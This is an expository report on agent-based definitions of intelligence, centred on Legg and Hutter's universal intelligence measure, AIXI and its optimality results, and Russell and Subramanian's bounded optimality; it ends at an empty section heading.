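# Agent-based definitions of intelligence and Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

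## What an agent-based definition of intelligence says

An agent-based definition of intelligence ties the intelligence of a system that perceives and acts to how successfully it behaves. The best-known example comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who wrote in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Here the agent is the system being judged, which may be a person, a rat or a program, and the environment is everything it interacts with. Legg and Hutter then turned this definition into a formula, universal intelligence, which sums an agent's success over all computable environments and gives simpler environments more weight. There are other agent-based definitions. In 1997 Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote of an "agent-based" view of AI and compared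 four precise definitions of what it means for an agent to act well.

Legg and Hutter based their definition on ten by psychologists, among them Dearborn's "capacity to learn or to profit by experience" and Sternberg's "successful intelligence", a person's skill at getting whatever he or she wants out of life in a given society. They found that the ten shared the idea of an individual dealing with something outside itself, and some idea of success or profit, which implies a goal. The emphasis on learning and adapting also implied that the individual does not fully know the environment in advance. The ten agree partly because Legg and Hutter grouped them for their shared perspective and discussed definitions that fit less well separately.

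### Earlier versions in AI research

AI researchers had described intelligence in similar terms for decades. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, described intelligent action as behaviour that suits "the ends of the system" and adapts to the demands of the environment, though they still used the scope of human action as their standard.

In *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence*, the roboticist James Albus (1991) defined intelligence without using humans as the standard, as "the ability of a system to act appropriately in an uncertain environment". He considered an action appropriate if it raises the probability of success, and defined success as achieving subgoals that serve the system's ultimate goal. That goal comes from outside the system, from designers and operators for a machine and from natural selection for an animal. Albus wanted the definition to cover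 a robot spot-welding car bodies, a bee navigating a field of flowers and a human writing a poem, with a thermostat at the bottom of the scale.

Two further versions date from 1995. David Fogel, who worked on evolutionary computation, called a system intelligent if it "generates adaptive behaviour to meet goals in a range of environments", a phrase that Legg and Hutter quote as a forerunner of their own. Russell and Peter Norvig published the first edition of their textbook, whose second chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, describes an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors (Russell and Norvig, 1995). An outside observer sets a performance measure, which defines success. For every sequence of percepts, an ideal rational agent takes the action expected to do best by that measure, given its evidence and built-in knowledge.

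The word "expect" matters because whether an action is rational depends on what the agent could foresee, not on how the action turns out. Russell and Norvig imagine a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen from an airliner at 33,000 feet. Crossing was still rational because he could not have foreseen the door. They add that a pedestrian with radar for falling doors would have been more successful but no more rational.

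John McCarthy, who helped to name the field, gave the shortest version in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), where he defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The words "computational part" exclude whatever strength, physical speed or good equipment adds to success. A strong person may therefore achieve much more than a weak one without being more intelligent.

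These writers differ most sharply over learning. Albus holds that a creature needs learning to become more intelligent but not to be intelligent, since many animals behave intelligently on instinct alone. Russell and Norvig are warier of built-in knowledge. Their example is a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle carries on and goes through the motions of plugging the nest. Its behaviour fails because evolution built in the assumption that it still has the ball. Legg and Hutter give learning the most weight, because coping with situations that nobody could wholly anticipate is central to what they mean by a wide range of environments.

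### What the view replaced

Older definitions in psychology tended to list mental faculties. A statement that 52 experts signed in the 1990s described intelligence as a very general capability that involves, among other things, reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter do not dispute the list, but they treat the faculties as causes of intelligence, so a machine could be intelligent through capacities that humans lack. They also object that some faculty definitions rely on terms that themselves need defining. Lewis Terman, for example, defined intelligence as "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", which leaves abstract thinking undefined.

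Defining intelligence by its effects does not tell us how to build an intelligent system, which was the question that troubled McCarthy. Asked whether there was a solid definition of intelligence that did not refer back to human intelligence, he answered "Not yet", because nobody could say in general which computational procedures count as intelligent. He wrote this in November 2007, a month before the date on Legg and Hutter's paper. Their definition would not have answered his objection, because it does not specify which procedures an intelligent system uses.

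AI researchers also tended to measure machines against people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes Marvin Minsky's description of the field's aim as making machines do things that "would require intelligence if done by men". The most famous comparison is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge converses by teletype with a person and a machine, and the machine should count as intelligent if it can pass for human. McCarthy called the test one-sided because passing it is good evidence of intelligence, but an intelligent machine could fail by knowing too little about people to imitate one.

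Legg and Hutter note that to pass the Turing test, a machine has to hide its skill at arithmetic and fake typing errors, which have nothing to do with intelligence. They report that judges in one Turing test contest took a human for a machine, and one judge explained that "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". An agent-based definition replaces resemblance to a human with success at a goal, but it still relies on outward behaviour. It is therefore open to an old objection to the Turing test, that a vast table of stored answers could behave well without any real intelligence. Legg and Hutter are content to call such a table intelligent if it works in a wide range of environments.

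### The loop between agent and environment

Legg and Hutter illustrate the simple arrangement behind the informal definitions with what they call the Two Coins Game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses how many heads will show before the coins settle. The player keeps both coins if the guess is right and gets nothing otherwise.

The player is the agent, and whatever supplies the coins, tosses them and pays out is the environment. Each guess is an action. The environment responds with a percept, which consists of an observation (how the coins landed) and a reward (1 dollar or 0). The reward is a number that indicates how good the agent's present situation is. The history is the full record of percepts and actions up to a given moment. The environment moves first, so Legg and Hutter write the history as o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂..., where o stands for observation, r for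 reward and a for action.

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each action, for every possible history. "Always guess one head" is a policy, and so is "guess whichever number has come up most often so far". The environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept for every history. The value of a policy in an environment, written V, is the total reward an agent can expect from following that policy there. If the interaction never ends, that total can grow without limit, so Legg and Hutter limit the total reward an environment can give.

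Two fair coins can land in four equally likely ways, two of which show exactly one head. Guessing "one head" therefore wins half the rounds on average, and either other guess wins a quarter. Over a hundred rounds, the policy of always guessing "one head" earns an average of 50 dollars, and either other policy earns 25. Legg and Hutter point out that biased coins can change the best guess. If each coin here lands heads nine times in ten, the best guess is "two heads".

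| Guess | Chance of winning, fair coins | Chance of winning, coins that land heads 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No heads | 25% | 1% |
| One head | 50% | 18% |
| Two heads | 25% | 81% |

Always guessing one head is the best policy at the fair table but a poor one at the crooked table. A player who keeps count loses a little at the start and then does nearly as well as possible at both. An observer who watched only the fair game would have no reason to prefer the player who counts, and might rank that player lower. The advantage of counting appears once the environment varies, which is why the phrase "a wide range of environments" matters so much to the definition.

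An agent has to find out what its goal is, and Legg and Hutter did not want to assume that every agent understands language. They instead convey the goal through a reward channel, much as a trainer uses treats to teach a dog a trick. The environment sends the reward, and the agent's one fixed aim is to collect as much of it as it can. Whoever designs the environment sets the agent's task by deciding what earns reward.

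Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward, used this framework before 2007, and control engineers use the same one under other names. It does not specify how the agent works internally, so a policy could come from a learning program, a formula that prints the digits of a number, or a person pressing keys.

### A definition is not a test

Nobody can measure exactly how well an agent satisfies Legg and Hutter's definition, because that would require running the agent through every environment. They respond by comparing their definition to the mathematician Per Martin-Löf's definition of randomness. Under his definition, an infinite sequence of digits is random if it has no significant regularity or, equivalently, if no program can compress it significantly. This definition is precise, but no test can settle whether a given sequence meets it,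 because there is no end to the regularities one would have to rule out. In practice, statisticians check for a large number of patterns, which can establish only that a sequence contains none of those patterns.

If we defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them, and it would be random by definition. Legg and Hutter conclude that one should define the concept as cleanly as possible and then look for better tests. The psychologist Edwin Boring's 1923 remark that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure has the same problem. A programmer could combine separate routines for number sequences, shape puzzles and verbal analogies into a machine that might earn a respectable IQ but be almost useless at anything else.

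The comparison with randomness makes a good case for keeping definition and test apart, but it gives less support to this particular definition of intelligence. Mathematicians trust their definition of randomness partly because two ideas that look different, freedom from pattern and resistance to compression, provably pick out the same sequences. There is no similar theorem for intelligence, so we have to judge a proposed definition on other grounds.

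### Four standards for a definition

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked out such grounds in a 1950 book on the foundations of probability. He used the term explication for replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one that scientists can use. In his view, an explication can be more or less satisfactory but not true or false, because the original concept is too vague to settle the matter. He named four standards for judging one: similarity to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, applied these standards to intelligence, and Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, used them to compare six rival definitions. This report uses them too.

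Similarity means that the new concept should fit most, though not necessarily all, of the cases in which people used the old one. Carnap's example, which Chen retells, is "fish", a word that once covered whales and seals. Zoologists gave up part of that usage for a concept that was more useful to science. According to Wang, a definition of intelligence must apply to ordinary human beings, or it would be about something else. It also shouldn't be so narrow that it rules out animal and machine intelligence by definition, and a definition that included every sorting program would be too broad to be useful.

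On exactness, Wang objects to defining intelligence through "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness", because these are no easier to define. If intelligence comes in degrees, the definition should also give some guidance on how to determine the degree. Mathematics helps make a definition exact but is not sufficient. The axioms of probability are perfectly precise, yet people still dispute what a probability is when they apply them.

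Carnap calls a concept fruitful if it helps scientists state many general laws. Wang adds that a definition of intelligence should help a designer decide which features of human intelligence to reproduce and which to leave out. Chen treats testability as a sign of fruitfulness but grants that only later science can show whether a concept was fruitful. Simplicity matters least in Carnap's scheme, in the sense that nobody disputes it. Wang wants it because a simpler concept is easier to use.

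The standards can conflict, and Wang concedes that each researcher weighs them subjectively. The resulting definitions support his point, since they differ from each other and from Legg and Hutter's. Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", and Chen defines it as the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions.

Carnap concluded that people had been using the word "probability" for two things, the degree to which evidence supports a claim and the frequency of an event in the long run, and that no broader concept covered both. "Intelligence" may also refer to two separate things. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns faster and the adult can do more, so the answer depends on whether intelligence means speed of learning or current ability. They choose speed of learning, within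 the limits that the problem imposes.

By these standards, the informal sentence does well on similarity and simplicity but is weak on exactness. Chen warns against definitions that rely on words such as "broad" or "complex", which readers can interpret as they like, and the same objection applies to "a wide range of environments". One examiner might test an agent on fifty board games and another might test it in fifty kitchens, and both could call their range wide. They could then rank the same two agents in opposite orders, and the sentence gives no way to decide which ranking is right.

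## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, step by step

Legg and Hutter's formula settles the disagreement between the board-game examiner and the kitchen examiner by including both sets of tests, along with every other test that a computer could run, and by fixing how much each one counts:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Υ is a capital upsilon, and Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of an agent that follows the policy π. To calculate it, one multiplies the value V that the policy earns in each environment μ by the weight 2^(−K(μ)), then adds up the results for all the environments in E.

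### The policy and the environment

The expression π(a₂ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂) is the probability that an agent with policy π chooses a₂ as its second action, given the two percepts and one action before it. A deterministic agent gives one action a probability of 1 and the rest 0. The policy can depend on the whole history, so something that happened in the first round can affect what the agent does in the thousandth. Legg and Hutter require only that actions and percepts come from finite lists and that each reward is a fraction between 0 and 1.

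The environment μ works the same way, but it assigns probabilities to percepts instead of actions. In the Two Coins Game with fair coins, for example, μ gives the percept "one head, reward 1" a probability of 1/2 if the player has just guessed "one head".

The set E contains only environments whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. There are far more possible probability rules than programs, so most of the rules have no finite description and nobody could test an agent on them. Most would also have too little structure for an agent to learn anything. Environments in E can still be random. For a fair coin, μ only has to give heads a probability of one half, which a very short program can do even though no program can predict the tosses. Legg and Hutter add that there is no evidence that the physical universe falls outside E.

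### Value without a discount rate

Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 in each, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent has 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up in round 640, and after 1,000 rounds it leads by 936 to 900. Which agent has done better depends on the weight given to later rewards.

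The usual solution is to discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that lies i rounds ahead by γ^i, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 when it is ten rounds away and 0.004 when it is a hundred rounds away. An agent with this discount rate effectively plans about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter objected that some task will always need a longer horizon. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They also wanted a single definition, and each choice of γ would give a different one. They considered dividing later rewards by i² instead, which makes an agent look ahead in proportion to its age, but chose the simpler approach of including in E only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. V is then the expected total reward.

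The Two Coins Game breaks this rule because it can pay out a dollar a round forever. It would satisfy the rule if round k paid 1/2^k. The prizes would then add up to 1, and always guessing "one head" with fair coins would have a value of 1/2. But half the total reward would be at stake in the first round and less than a thousandth would be left after the tenth, so a player who needed ten rounds to notice that the coins were crooked would gain almost nothing by noticing. If round k paid 1/(k(k+1)) instead, the prizes would still add up to 1, but an eleventh of the total would remain after ten rounds. How much the future matters therefore depends on how each environment spreads its rewards over time, instead of on a discount rate. E contains both versions of the game, and an agent's score depends on how it does in each.

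### Why simple environments count more

The members of E cannot all have the same weight, because E is infinite and the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter chose the weights by considering what an agent should believe when several explanations fit what it has seen.

An intelligence test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, because the k-th number seems to be 2k. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, followed by 58. People prefer 10 because they apply Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter conclude that using the razor well is part of intelligence, even though definitions of intelligence rarely mention it.

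Using Occam's razor well does not guarantee success. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone lays out twenty ten-dollar notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player wins the note by answering "yes" and loses it by answering "no". By the thirteenth note any sensible player will say "yes" every time, but a player who says "yes" to that one gets shot. A less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might say "no" and live. As with Russell and Norvig's pedestrian and the falling cargo door, the outcome of a single case is a poor guide to how well the agent chose. A measure of intelligence should therefore reward using the razor on average, and giving simple environments more weight does this.

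This argument assumes that Occam's razor works, though it might appear to establish it. Occam's razor is a rule about what to believe, and an agent that follows it will do well on average if most of the environments it meets are simple. Legg and Hutter ensure this by giving simpler environments more weight.

They also distinguish complexity from difficulty. An environment might have thousands of interacting parts and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, which would make it complex but very easy. The weights depend on complexity because Occam's razor applies to explanations of the environment, not to strategies for doing well in it.

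### Kolmogorov complexity

To measure simplicity, Legg and Hutter use Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing. For a string of symbols x, the definition is

K(x) = the smallest length(p) for which U(p) = x

where p is a program and U is the reference machine, the universal computer that runs it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A string of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a high one. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^n shorter programs, so most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. Fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more.

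An environment is a rule, not a string, so Legg and Hutter number the environments in a list and define K(μ) as the complexity of μ's number. K(μ) depends on the choice of reference machine, but for any two machines, their values differ by at most a fixed number of bits.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) is the chance of producing the environment's shortest program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 2-bit program has a chance of 1/4 and a 3-bit program 1/8. On the kind of reference machine that Legg and Hutter use, no program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to no more than 1. The agent's value in each environment is also at most 1, so Υ cannot exceed 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that Υ never reaches 0 or 1. One environment gives full reward whatever the agent does and another gives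 none, so no agent can fail everywhere or succeed everywhere.

No program can calculate K for every string. If one could, someone could use it to write a short program that goes through all possible strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity is more than a million bits. But that program would be much shorter than a million bits, so the string it printed would have a complexity of less than a million bits, which is a contradiction. In *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Catt (2022) reports proving with Michael Norrish that K is uncomputable, in a form that a computer has checked line by line. One can keep finding shorter programs for a string without ever knowing, in general, that the latest is the shortest. Υ depends on K, so researchers can only approximate it.

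### From words to symbols

Most parts of the informal sentence have a counterpart in the formula.

| Words in the sentence | Part of the formula |
|---|---|
| "an agent's" | the policy π |
| "ability to achieve" | the value V |
| "goals" | no symbol of its own; the rewards that each μ sends stand in for goals |
| "in a wide range of environments" | the sum over every μ in E |
| (no words) | the weight 2^(−K(μ)) |

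The last row matters most for the two examiners. The sentence refers to a wide range of environments but doesn't specify how much each should count, and without weights the sum has no definite value. Someone could accept the sentence and still reject the weights, because those come from the separate argument about Occam's razor.

A small example shows how much the weights affect the result. Suppose E had only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. These numbers are invented, because nobody can calculate the real ones. The generalist does well in the two simplest environments and poorly in the most complex one. The specialist is perfect in the most complex environment and useless in the other two.

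| Complexity | Weight | Generalist's value | Generalist's points | Specialist's value | Specialist's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.006 | 1 | 0.031 |
| Total | | | 0.281 | | 0.031 |

The generalist scores nine times as much as the specialist. A plain average would have put them at 0.53 and 0.33, so most of the gap comes from the weights. A specialist that is perfect in the 2-bit environment and useless in the other two would score 0.25, which is close to the generalist's total. The formula therefore favours agents that do well in simple environments, and an agent can do that without being very general. The full sum, though, covers infinitely many environments, and an agent that handled only one would score nothing in the rest.

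### A ladder of agents

To check that the formula gives sensible results, Legg and Hutter use it to rank a series of agents. They consider which patterns each agent could exploit, without calculating any scores, and ask whether the resulting order matches intuition.

An agent that acts at random scores lowest, except for agents that actively try to fail. It still gets some reward in environments that give it regardless of what the agent does, but it misses even the simplest patterns.

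Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also has a very low score. Its value in chess is very high, but chess is only one environment and has a small weight. If the shortest program for chess took 1,000 bits, the weight would be a decimal with about 300 zeros after the point. Legg and Hutter remark that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

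The next agent is a simple learner that keeps a table of the average reward that has followed each action for each observation. When it sees an observation again, it takes the action with the highest average nine times out of ten and a random action the rest of the time. Legg and Hutter rank it above both the random agent and Deep Blue because many environments contain some pattern that it can learn with the table.

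The table learner fails in an environment that rewards alternating between two actions, up and down. The agent observes nothing. In round k it receives a reward of 2^(−k) if its latest action differs from the one before, and nothing otherwise. The best strategy is to alternate, but the learner's table doesn't record its own previous action. An agent whose table covers the last two rounds can learn to alternate, so Legg and Hutter rank it higher.

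Even this agent considers only the next reward, so it does badly on a playground slide. At the bottom of the slide, an agent can rest, which gives a reward of 2^(−k−4) in round k, or climb, which gives nothing. After climbing, it slides down in the next round whatever it does, and sliding in round k gives 2^(−k). Always resting gives 1/32 + 1/64 + 1/128 and so on, for a total of 1/16, while always climbing gives 1/4 in the second round, 1/16 in the fourth, 1/64 in the sixth and so on, for a total of 1/3. Climbing therefore gives more than five times the reward, but an agent that maximises its next reward will rest except when it climbs at random. Legg and Hutter therefore add an agent that maximises the sum of its next two expected rewards, and this agent learns to climb.

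Legg and Hutter argue for all these rankings but do not prove them. They write that one agent does better than another "in general", or that the result is what we would expect. In the alternating environment, a random agent changes its action half the time, so on average it collects half the available reward. The table learner tends to repeat whichever action once earned it something, which is wrong here, so it will usually earn less. To prove that the learner scores higher overall, they would have to show that its gains in other environments outweigh losses like this one. The alternating environment is also very simple, so its weight may be considerable.

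A longer memory can also slow learning. A table that covers two rounds has many more entries than a table that covers one, so the agent needs more experience to fill it. If only the latest observation matters, the agent with the shorter memory will learn faster. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that it is usually hard to prove which of two more complex agents has the higher score. They also leave open where humans would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses, so they wonder whether some learning algorithms might score about as well as a person.

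### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter devised, has the highest possible universal intelligence. It first gives every environment μ in E a probability that matches its weight, 2^(−K(μ)). After each percept, it follows Bayes' rule, raising the probability of the environments that made that percept likely and lowering that of the others. It then considers every possible future and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

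The Two Coins Game illustrates this process. Suppose there were only two possible environments: fair coins, with a complexity of 2 bits, and coins that land heads nine times in ten, with a complexity of 5 bits. The weights are 1/4 and 1/32, so the agent starts by treating fair coins as eight times as likely. It expects "one head" to win 46% of the time and "two heads" 31%, so it guesses "one head". If both coins land heads, the odds in favour of fair coins fall from 8 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1, and each guess now has about a 41% chance of winning. If both coins land heads again, "two heads" has a 57% chance of winning and "one head" 32%, so the agent changes its guess after two rounds.

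The player sees the coins whatever the guess, so experimenting brings no advantage in this game. In most environments, though, an agent can discover what an action does only by trying it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, explain in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring. It tries an unfamiliar action when it expects the information to bring enough extra reward later, and stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain.

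The proof that AIXI has the highest score is short. If we draw an environment at random, using the weights as probabilities, and don't tell the agent which one it is in, the agent's expected reward is Υ, the sum of its value in each environment times that environment's weight. Catt writes this as Υ(π) = V(π, ξ), where ξ is the mixture of all the environments. AIXI is the policy with the highest value in ξ, so it also has the highest Υ.

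This does not make AIXI the best agent in each environment. Hutter gives an example of two environments in which the first action determines all later reward. In one, option A leads to heaven, with full reward forever, and option B leads to hell, with no reward. In the other, the outcomes are swapped. An agent that does not know which environment it is in has to guess, and either choice leads to hell in one of the two.

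No computer can run AIXI, because AIXI depends on K. But Leike and Hutter proved that if later rewards count for less and less, a computable agent can come as close to the top score as one likes. The agent needs only a table of AIXI's actions after every possible history up to some length, because rewards beyond that point make little difference. The table is finite, so some program contains it, but there is no general method for working out the entries.

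### Which came first

In their 2007 paper, Legg and Hutter start from ordinary ideas about intelligence, turn them into a formula and then identify the agent with the highest score. Hutter had already described this agent in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He called it AIξ and built it by combining decision theory with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which already gave simpler explanations more weight. In the same paper he defined an "intelligence order relation", under which one policy is at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward under the mixture ξ is at least as high after every possible history. AIξ ranks highest because it was designed to maximise that expected reward.

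Hutter wrote that proving the ordering reliable, which he believed it was, would also prove AIξ "universally optimal". He had no such proof, and he found it hard to say what optimality should mean for this kind of agent, writing that "we cannot have a proof if we don't know what to prove". In his 2007 chapter *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, he still presented AIXI's optimality as something he expected, not as a theorem.

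The formula for Υ came later. *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005) gave a short account of the measure, and the full paper followed in 2007. In the full paper, Legg and Hutter say they derived Υ from the order relation, which Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations. Υ is simpler because it depends only on the reward an agent can expect at the outset. It can therefore rank any two agents, while the order relation cannot rank them if one is ahead after some histories and behind after others. Later presentations start with Υ and derive AIXI from it. A slide in *Unifying Foundations of Intelligent Agents* (Hutter, 2016) gives the formula first and lists AIXI on the last line as the "most intelligent agent".

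AIXI's top score therefore follows from how Legg and Hutter constructed the measure. Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI is the upper bound "by definition". With different weights, the top scorer would be whichever agent began with those weights as its beliefs. In the three-environment example, swapping the weights of the 2-bit and 5-bit environments would raise the specialist's score to 0.25 and lower the generalist's to 0.15. The top score is evidence that AIXI is intelligent only if there are independent reasons to accept the weights.

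People can work backwards to a formula and still arrive at a good one. The case for this one would be stronger with evidence that AIXI performs well by some standard that Hutter did not build into it. Legg and Hutter thought they had such evidence, citing a theorem that AIXI eventually performs as well as possible wherever a general agent can do so, including in many standard problems of prediction, classification and learning from reward. This would have been a real discovery, because AIXI's definition does not mention eventual success in any particular environment.

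Later results weakened this case considerably. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI does not learn to act optimally in every computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts that researchers had conjectured the opposite, and that with a bad choice of starting weights AIXI may never act optimally. It can keep collecting a decent reward and never try the action that would reveal a better one. Leike and Hutter add that the theorem about eventual success does not apply to the full class of computable environments. AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, but they proved that every other policy is too, including one that does nothing. They concluded that no remaining optimality result for AIXI is both non-trivial and independent of the reference machine.

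It is less clear that AIXI should have passed the test of eventual success. Catt describes an agent called Inq, which he and his colleagues proved learns to act optimally in the long run. To do so, it has to keep exploring. They also proved that any agent that learns to act optimally in the long run will eventually be incapacitated, because it will try something from which it cannot recover. An agent that never takes such a risk may be missing something better, but it might also be behaving sensibly.

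Some positive results do not depend on the choice of weights in this way. According to Leike and Hutter, an agent of the same design that considers only a certain class of environments learns to act optimally, as long as it looks further and further ahead. In these environments every situation remains reachable from every other, so no mistake is permanent. AIXI learns to predict the rewards that its own policy will bring, but not those it would have received by acting differently. These results show that the design is a good way of learning in some settings, but not that Υ is the right way to compare agents across all of them.

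### The current form of the theory

*An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024), a 500-page textbook for late undergraduates, gives the fullest recent account. They call it both a prequel and a sequel to Hutter's earlier book on AIXI, since it explains the background more gently and covers twenty years of later work, including practical approximations. Catt's thesis includes an adapted version of the textbook's opening chapter, which defines universal intelligence as the value of a policy in the mixture ξ before any interaction with the environment.

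This is the same idea as in 2007, but the agent now moves first and the set of environments is larger. It is larger because the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. One can treat the missing probability as the chance that the environment ends or the agent dies. The larger set is mathematically convenient because the mixture of all these environments is itself in the set.

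Some researchers have also changed what the agent maximises. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function, which assigns a number to each complete history, so environments need to send only observations. A best policy still exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make very little difference to the utility.

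The return of discounting is the change that matters most for the definition. Environments no longer have to limit their total reward, so a game that pays a dollar a round forever now fits once its rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. But someone has to choose the discount, which Legg and Hutter had tried to avoid, and that choice can change which agent has the higher value. If γ is 0.95, the agent that earns 0.9 in every round has a value of 0.9, and the one that explores for 80 rounds before earning 1.0 a round has a value of 0.21. If γ is 0.999, the explorer's value rises to 0.94, while the other agent's stays at 0.9.

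## Rational agents with unlimited and limited computing power

AIXI can compute for any length of time before each action, because the environment doesn't change until AIXI acts. The formula for Υ ignores the time and memory that any agent uses, so an agent that took a century over each move would score the same as one that made the same moves in a second. Stuart Russell wanted a definition of intelligence that accounted for limits on time and memory, and he compared four candidates. Russell and Subramanian defined all four in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) and built a simple agent that provably satisfies bounded optimality, the one they preferred.

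### Four kinds of rationality

A perfectly rational agent, like the ideal rational agent in Russell and Norvig's textbook, always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given the information it has received. Russell and Subramanian object that no agent can work out the expected utility before the situation changes, except in trivial environments. In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), Russell adds that we cannot maximise utility even on a chessboard, a tiny part of the world with known rules and nothing hidden.

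A calculatively rational agent eventually arrives at the action that would have been right when it started thinking. According to Russell and Subramanian, AI researchers had mostly studied this kind of rationality. They tended to design a program that was correct in principle and then look for ways to speed it up. A chess program of this kind will choose the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. Russell and Subramanian also suspected, but could not prove, that such programs are poor starting points for fast ones.

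Metalevel rationality concerns how an agent chooses what to think about. The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that an agent should maximise expected utility after allowing for the time and effort that deliberation takes. A chess player who is rational in this sense and has three minutes for a move examines the lines of play that lead to the best choice anyone could reach in that time. But working out which lines to examine also takes time, and Russell and Subramanian point out that it is often harder than choosing the move.

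Rough versions of metalevel rationality are still useful. Russell notes that human players seem to consider a few dozen lines of play at most and don't waste time working out how they would win if the opponent replied badly. He wrote game-playing programs that estimate which calculation is likely to improve the decision fastest and do that one next. These programs played well, but their way of allocating time isn't guaranteed to be the best.

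A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program that its machine can run. Bounded optimality compares whole programs, so each program's score reflects any time it spends deciding what to think about. Russell argues that a limited agent cannot sensibly aim at rational actions. In his view, if the agent cannot possibly calculate what it should do, the question of what it should do has no answer, and one can ask only which configuration of the agent would do best on average over the decisions it will face.

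### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian distinguish between a machine M, a program l that runs on it, and the resulting policy f, which they call an agent function. While the program is still calculating, the policy's action is to do nothing. Two programs that reach the same decisions at different speeds therefore have different policies.

A utility function U scores the whole history of the environment, and an environment together with its utility function is a task environment. The designer may have several environments in mind and give each a probability p(μ). The value of a policy is then an average:

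V(f, E) = Σ p(μ) V(f, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The perfectly rational policy has the highest average of all possible policies:

f_opt = argmax V(f, E), over all policies f

Here "argmax" means the f that makes the value highest. The machine does not appear in this definition, yet each machine can produce only some policies:

Feasible(M) = every policy f that some program l produces when it runs on M

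Usually f_opt is not one of them. A policy is computable if some program eventually returns each of its actions, but it is feasible on M only if each action arrives on time. Bounded optimality considers only the programs that M can run:

l_opt = argmax V(Agent(l, M), E), over all programs l that run on M

Agent(l, M) stands for the policy that program l produces on machine M. Suppose M is a personal computer with 8 megabytes of memory and the task is tournament chess. The memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Because this number is finite, at least one program has the best expected results against a given set of opponents, although most of the programs cannot play legal chess. A program that searched every line to the end would not be among the best, because it would lose on time.

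Russell wanted a definition of intelligence "that would necessarily have a solution". Bounded optimality meets that requirement, but it does not tell anyone how to find the solution. The designer, rather than the agent, must decide what to compute. The designer's time is also limited, though a designer can spend years on a program that will have seconds to act. Russell and Subramanian expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for more complex programs. They wrote that their proposal to characterise AI as the study of bounded optimality "may, or may not, stand the test of time".

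Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Computer scientists usually ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms, so an algorithm that always takes twice as long as another counts as equally good. A program is asymptotically bounded optimal if, on a machine k times faster, its worst result is at least as good as any rival's worst result on the original machine. The same k must work against every rival and in all environments above some level of complexity. Russell and Subramanian showed how to build programs that meet this standard whether the deadline is early or late. Such a program runs other programs in sequence, each designed for a deadline twice as long as the previous one's. If a signal announces the deadline, the program returns the best answer it has so far.

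### The mail sorter

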